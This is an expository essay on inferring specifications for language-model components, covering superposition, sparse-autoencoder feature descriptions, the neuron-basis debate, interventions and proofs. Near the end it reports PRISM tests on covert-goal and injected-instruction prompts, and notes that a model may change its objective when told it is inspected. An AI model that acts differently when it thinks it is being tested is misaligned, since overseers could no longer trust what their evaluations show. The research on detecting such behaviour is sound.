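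Even a small alphabet and a simple task can produce a large machine. Weiss and colleagues trained a network to recognize flat JSON lists written with eight symbols, and it classified every training and test string correctly. The extracted machine had reached 441 states when time ran out, partly because the network also accepted malformed lists such as "[S,". The method adds states only when they are needed to match the network's outputs, so a smaller machine would leave out some of the network's mistakes.

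## Inferring specifications for components of large language models

On paper, one can mine a specification for part of a language model in the same way as for part of a program. Run the model on many texts, record the activations in one layer, and look for a statement that fits them. The terms correspond as follows:

| Program | Language model | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Program point | A layer, at one token of a text | Every token is a visit, so one text gives hundreds of related samples |
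| Variable | A neuron or a learned feature | It has no name and may mix several concepts |
| Test suite | A collection of texts | Nobody wrote the texts to test this component |
| Template | A form of description, such as "active on text about X" | The description is in ordinary language |
| Verifier | An intervention or a proof | An intervention covers only the inputs tried |
| Programmer's intention | None for a single component | |

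A language model keeps a vector for each token, called the residual stream, and every layer adds something to it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) compares it to a shared memory. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from other tokens, and neurons then process each token separately. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron's contribution as its activation a, which depends on the input, multiplied by a fixed vector w. A neuron's specification therefore needs to state when a is large and how adding w changes the model's output.

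### Superposition and learned features

For several years, most researchers thought neurons were a poor choice of variable, though an obvious one, because a neuron can be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) gave the example of a neuron in an image model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

The usual explanation is superposition. According to this hypothesis, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap. For example, two neurons can represent three concepts if the directions are 120 degrees apart:

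| Concept present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A later layer measures how strongly A is present by multiplying the two activations by A's two values and adding the results. If only A is present, doing this for each concept gives 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C, and replacing negative numbers with zero removes the interference. If A and B are both present, the activations add up to 0.5 and 0.87, which gives 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B and −1 for C, so both concepts are still recognizable, but at half strength. If all three are present, the activations cancel out and the information is lost. Superposition therefore works only if most concepts are absent most of the time.

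Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* recounts an Anthropic experiment in which a tiny network with 30 neurons had to store 400 concepts. When all the concepts occurred constantly, the network learned only 30 of them, one per neuron. When the concepts were rarer, it packed three into two neurons, as in the table, or four into three.

Under superposition, a rule about neuron 1 alone describes a mixture of A, B and C. Many researchers therefore use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that turns a layer's activations x into a much longer list of features, most of them zero, and then reconstructs x from that list. Training minimizes

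‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the features' sizes)

Here x̂ is the reconstruction, and λ controls how strongly training penalizes using many features. The features are derived variables in Daikon's terms, except that their definitions come from another round of training, whereas a derived variable such as the sum of an array has a fixed definition. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, note that the features are not the only way to decompose the activations, and that individual features can change between training runs.

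### The dispute about neurons

In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had given up on neurons too early. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped discover some of the original examples of superposition and now thinks they were misread. Part of the evidence comes from InceptionV1, the image model in which researchers first studied the problem. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were interpretable. In a version with the same size and training data, but with architectural improvements that other researchers had since developed for different reasons, 99% to 100% of them were interpretable.

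Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand 2% to 4%. In his account, most neurons that appear to mix jobs do so because one job gradually expanded. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

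Cammarata warns that the 90% depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations one includes. This matters more for a specification than for a general impression of the network, because a precise condition must also be correct for weak activations.

Two other studies from November 2026 support him in part. In a model with 35 billion weights, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*) set the weakest 92.2% of the activations they studied to zero, and prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Shone and Dunlap (2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*) studied what neurons add to the output instead of what activates them, and found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the sampled cases.

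One example is a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active for a question about a password-cracking tool and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely, and both answers begin with that word (the tool is John the Ripper). Judged by its inputs, the neuron is polysemantic, and an automatic description of those inputs did not include "John". A specification miner that records only when the neuron is active would miss its effect on the output.

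The main objection concerns the number of neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeats the Goodfire test on 23 open models and measures how many neurons each one needs per token to keep the rise in error at 2.9%. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% to 21.5%, but their number rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Goodfire's low figure also left out a group of neurons that is always on. With that group included, Goodfire's model keeps about 18% of its active neurons at the same rise in error.

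Both sides can be right, because a neuron may be easy to describe even if every prediction depends on many thousands of them. The recent results make it more plausible that a typical neuron can be described briefly, but they do little to reduce the number of descriptions needed to explain an answer. Shone and Dunlap themselves report that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although these neurons generally represent related concepts. The 90% figure is still Cammarata's own estimate, which inneratom-ai plans to test.

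### How many candidates there are

In the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, each layer selects groups totaling 4,096 neurons for each token, in addition to the group that is always on. The selected neurons form 8.4 million pairs and 11.4 billion triples, about 200,000 times as many triples as Daikon had at an average program point of the C program replace. The features of a million-feature sparse autoencoder form 500 billion pairs.

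Daikon could handle its candidates because most of them state an exact relation, which the first few samples refute. Exact relations between activations are rare, so a miner would need looser templates, such as "these two neurons are never strongly active on the same token". Many false candidates of this kind survive. Suppose that each neuron is strongly active on one token in 1,000, independently of the others. Two given neurons then coincide on one token in a million, so the probability that they never coincide in a million tokens is

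(1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 37%

About 3.1 million of the 8.4 million pairs would appear to exclude each other by chance. With ten million tokens, only about 380 such pairs would remain, but 99% of the triples would still never have been strongly active together. Prophecy's rules for CLIP were perfect on the training images but no better than chance on other images, which can happen when a tool searches among so many variables.

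Daikon's abstract types rule out comparisons between variables that never interact, but they would not help much in a large language model, where all neurons add to the same residual stream. Current methods avoid searching for relations between components by describing one neuron or feature at a time.

### Descriptions as likely specifications

The standard way to describe a feature resembles Oca, in that a language model proposes and recorded data decide. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, use a typical version:

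1. Run the model on a large collection of documents and record how strongly each one activates the feature.
2. Show a language model ten snippets from documents with different levels of activation, with the activating words marked, and ask for a description of at most 20 words.
3. Give a language model the description and 50 documents, and ask it to estimate each document's level of activation.
4. Score the description by how well the estimated order matches the true one.

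The result is a likely specification, but the standard is looser than Oca's, which deletes a candidate after a single contradiction. Almost every description of a feature has exceptions, so researchers keep descriptions that score high enough. Dugan and colleagues required a score of at least 0.7 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

They then used the remaining features to detect AI-written text. On one test set of unfamiliar texts, the detector scored 92.2 out of 100, the same as with all the features, while a conventionally trained neural detector scored 75.2. This shows that the features are useful, but it doesn't test their descriptions, because the detector uses only the features' activations.

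*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) defines the precision of a feature description as the share of matching text that activates the feature, and its recall as the share of the feature's activations that the description explains. Suppose a feature is active exactly on texts about dogs, and that out of 1,000 texts, 20 are about dogs and 100 are about animals, including dogs. The description "animals" then has 100% recall but only 20% precision. The description "black dogs" would have perfect precision but low recall. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) argues that most real failures are descriptions that are either too general, like "animals", or too specific, like "black dogs".

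In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), descriptions had an average precision of 85% and a recall of 64%. The paper attributes the low recall to prompt examples that were mostly strong activations, while the test included weak ones.

A harder test of precision is to ask a language model to write new texts that fit a description and check whether they activate the feature. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) scored descriptions this way. The default descriptions on Neuronpedia, a public website for features, scored between 16 and 38 out of 100, depending on the model and layer. Descriptions from a model the researchers trained for this purpose scored between 27 and 58.

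One example is a feature that responds to the programming language Dart. Neuronpedia described it as "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions", and a text about web pages written from this description did not activate the feature at all. The trained model's description named Dart and some of its libraries, and a text written from this description activated the feature strongly.

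Tigges and colleagues report that a language model given only a neuron's description can distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Precision could be much lower in ordinary use, where passages that activate the neuron may be rare. If the neuron is active in one passage in 1,000 and the error rate is 5% for both kinds of passage, then among 1,000 passages the model would correctly select about one and wrongly select about 50, for a precision of about 2%.

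### Features with exceptions

A description may score low because of a problem with the feature rather than the description. To separate the two causes, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested features without descriptions in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They gave a language model 15 texts that activate a feature, asked for ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new texts activated the feature.

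They applied this to a sparse autoencoder with a million features for the small model Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on a standard test of interpretability, 82 were active on at most half of the similar texts and 23 on at most a fifth. To check the similarity, the researchers asked people to compare the new texts with the originals without knowing which was which. The raters judged 79% of the texts that failed to activate the feature indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of the texts that activated it.

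Those 82 features are only 6% of the group. But before the test, Tian and colleagues removed about four fifths of the sampled features because they were too rare or stopped responding when the text was shortened. The remaining features were probably simpler than average. Sensitivity also fell as the number of features grew, so a larger list of derived variables is not necessarily better.

One known cause is feature absorption. A feature for mathematics may be inactive on a text about algebra because a more specific feature for algebra is already active, and leaving the general one at zero reduces the training penalty. The correct specification would be "mathematics, except where another feature is active in its place", and the list of exceptions would depend on all the other features. *DECODE* (2026) points out that tests of one feature at a time miss this problem because such a feature shows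 no defect when examined alone.

### Texts outside the collection

Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat description as a search through a fixed list of concepts for the one that best matches a neuron. This lets them bound the error in the same way as for a list of candidate invariants. With C concepts and n independent inputs, the measured accuracy of every concept is, with 95% confidence, within

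√( ln(2C / 0.05) / (2n) )

of its true accuracy. For 10,000 concepts and 10,000 inputs, this is about 2.5 percentage points. But accuracy is a weak measure for a neuron that is almost always inactive, since "never active" would score very well. If one considers only the inputs that activate the neuron, n counts only those. With 100 of them, the margin grows to 25 points.

This was derived and tested for image models, but the mathematics also applies to text if the samples are independent. Tokens from the same text are not independent. For example, the two million tokens that Tian and colleagues used come from 15,625 sequences of 128 tokens, so the effective sample size n is much closer to 15,625 than to two million.

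The bound also assumes that future inputs resemble the collection. Shone and Dunlap list dependence on datasets among the reasons researchers moved away from neurons, and cite a 2021 study by Bolukbasi and colleagues. The study found that neurons in the language model BERT seemed, from their strongest activations, to represent one concept in one dataset and a different concept in another. The study called this an interpretability illusion, and it is the same mistake as Daikon's range of 7 to 13 elements.

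The problem persists with much larger collections. Tigges and colleagues wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens. The highest recorded activation for the Dart feature was 80.6, but the text written from the better description reached 135.5. In both cases, a range inferred from the recorded activations would have been too narrow.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, responds to Goodfire's results by asking which texts they rest on. The post argues that safety research needs predictions for novel situations most of all. It proposes tests on gibberish, patterns that a model must learn from the prompt, system prompts, and prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training. A description that is right for ordinary web pages may fail on exactly these texts.

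### Regularities that the network does not use

Suppose that in every recorded text, one activation y is twice another activation x, and that the later layers use only x. Then y = 2x is a valid invariant, and y predicts the output as well as x does, but changing y would not affect the output. Programs also contain variables like y, such as a counter used only for debugging, and a programmer can recognize them by reading the code. In a network with thousands of activations per layer, one has to identify them by changing activations and checking whether the output changes.

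Hu and colleagues therefore distinguish information that activations represent from information that the network uses. The activations of OLMo-2-1B represent belief states, but the network may not use them, since interventions in that model failed.

A regularity may even come entirely from the texts. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that sparse autoencoders and several other methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to emotional scenes, because it did not correct for the number of regions tested. A sensible control for an interpretability method is to apply it to an untrained copy of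 the network and check whether its descriptions score lower.

Interventions test whether the network uses an activation. The simplest, ablation, sets a component's output to zero and measures how much the model's answers change. The component may never output zero in normal use, so some researchers insert its average value instead. Others copy in the activation from a different text and check whether the answer changes to match that text.

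Attention patterns alone do not reliably show which heads matter. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews studies in which heads with very pronounced patterns turned out to be unimportant, while some less conspicuous ones were essential. When researchers removed BERT's 144 heads one at a time, most removals had very little effect.

However, a small effect doesn't show that a component is useless. If two heads supply the same information and the later layers need only one of them, removing either alone changes nothing, but removing both causes an error. Other components can also compensate for a missing one, to a degree that varies with the input. A large effect shows that the component matters, but not what it does. Hu and colleagues recommend stating the supposed operation in advance and using it to predict which later quantities should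 change and which should not.

Tigges and colleagues come close to directly testing whether a description works as a specification, using a method that resembles Hoare's replacement of one subroutine with another. A language model predicts a neuron's strong activations token by token from the description alone, and these predictions replace the neuron. On average, they repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. The descriptions therefore capture most of what matters about strong activations, but a subroutine that did only 73% of the original's job would not be an acceptable replacement.

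All of these experiments are still tests on particular inputs. In specification mining, an intervention corresponds less to a verifier than to mutation testing.

### Proofs and compiled networks

A proof would cover every input, but the solvers that handled the aircraft network rely on units whose output is zero when off and linear when on. Attention uses exponentials, and the neurons in many recent language models multiply two computed values, so these solvers can't handle either exactly.

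In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained very small transformers to output the largest of a few numbers and proved lower bounds on the models' accuracy. Running a model on every input always proves such a bound, but for four numbers below 64 this takes 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, runs. A proof can be shorter if it uses an explanation of how the model works to cover many inputs at once, for instance that attention always favors larger numbers by some margin.

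The shorter proofs generally gave weaker limits. An explanation matches the weights only approximately, so the proof must allow for the small deviations adding up in the worst possible way. With many layers, the worst case soon becomes so bad that the limit is useless. A language model has far more layers, too many possible inputs to try them all, and no definition of a correct answer as clear as "the largest number".

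Researchers can also test inference methods on networks whose workings are already known. *Tracr* (Lindner et al., 2023) presents a compiler that translates programs written in a small language, such as one that sorts a list or checks whether brackets match, into the weights of a transformer. Because the compiler decides where each of the program's variables goes, researchers can compare an inferred description of a component with the right answer and calculate true precision and recall.

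These networks are much tidier than trained ones because the compiler gives each variable its own direction, so there is no superposition unless someone compresses the network afterwards. A method that fails on a compiled network is unlikely to work on a trained one, but success is weak evidence that it will.

### Recovering instructions from activations

Methods that infer a trained language model's current instructions, rather than a component's function, can also be tested against known answers. In *PRISM*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) recorded activations from one layer of Qwen3.5-9B during the last 128 tokens of each response. They trained a second model, also called PRISM, to list the prompt's instructions from these activations. The training rewarded each recovered instruction and penalized unsupported ones.

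They tested PRISM on 1,000 prompts of four kinds. Two of these were absent from the training data: prompts that give the model a covert goal, and prompts in which an attacker has hidden an instruction in a document or web page. The table also shows how many instructions PRISM recovered when the response tokens could not attend to the prompt during recording, and how many GPT-5.5 recovered from the text of the response alone:

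| Prompts | Recovered by PRISM | PRISM's unsupported items | PRISM, prompt blocked | GPT-5.5, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | 97.7% | 0.2% | 93.0% | 91.9% |
| Rules about role, style or format | 76.1% | 2.2% | 48.1% | 44.4% |
| Covert goals | 64.6% | 0.8% | 32.8% | 46.1% |
| Injected instructions | 68.5% | 4.8% | 41.2% | 53.6% |
| Average | 76.7% | 2.0% | 53.8% | 59.0% |

A recall of 77% with 2% unsupported items is far better than most results for single features. The 2% figure is lenient because the judges accepted any item that the prompt or the response supported, even if it was not on the reference list. The activations added little for ordinary requests, since the response already makes the request clear. They helped most with rules about role, style or format, where PRISM's recall was 32 percentage points higher than GPT-5.5's recall from the text.

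However, the reference lists contain what the prompt asked for, which the model may not have followed. In a test with 1,500 harmful prompts, Qwen3.5-9B never complied, yet PRISM still recovered 61.5% of the harmful instructions. As in Hu and colleagues' distinction, the activations represented instructions that the model did not carry out. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge this limit and propose new reference lists that mark which instructions the model followed. PRISM also infers the specification of only one prompt's task at a time, so it doesn't show what any component does in general.

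Gressel and colleagues mention that a model may adopt a different objective if its prompt states that it is under inspection. This affects every method that relies on recorded runs. If a model behaves differently when its input looks like a test, a miner can collect many consistent traces from tests and still infer the wrong rule for ordinary use.

### Correctness without an author

A neuron has nothing equivalent to the programmer's intention, which the judges considered when they compared Oca with Daikon. It has no name or comments to suggest a purpose, and training adjusts it only to improve the output of the whole network. If a neuron is active on legal texts and also on some recipes, we can't use an intended purpose to decide whether the recipes are a mistake. A network compiled from a program is an exception, because the person who wrote the program had an intention.

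One reply is that a description of what a component actually does may be enough. Tigges and colleagues define a neuron's role by what activates it and how later parts of the network use its output, without reference to a purpose. Such a description can predict the effect of removing the neuron and can also reveal changes. Shone and Dunlap compared models' neurons before and after additional training, and the differences helped an auditor find behaviors that the training had hidden in the models. The earlier version served as the reference, as the old component did when Philips engineers compared it with its replacement.

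But a description of what a component does can't identify a mistake that was there from the start. If a neuron reliably pushes the model toward a wrong answer, a complete description of its function will include this behavior, and the neuron will satisfy the description. A specification inferred from the array-sum program with the n − 1 bug would include the bug in the same way, except that the programmer could point out the error.

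A standard can also come from the network as a whole. In the aircraft network, the pattern of 48 units was the right specification for its layer because the earlier layers guaranteed it for the inputs in question, and it was sufficient for the later layers to output "clear of conflict". A loop invariant is justified in the same way, by its role in a proof. Justifying a layer's specification this way requires a precise statement of what the whole network must do. The engineers of the aircraft system could give one in terms of distances, angles and speeds, but nobody has written one for most of the tasks people give to language models.
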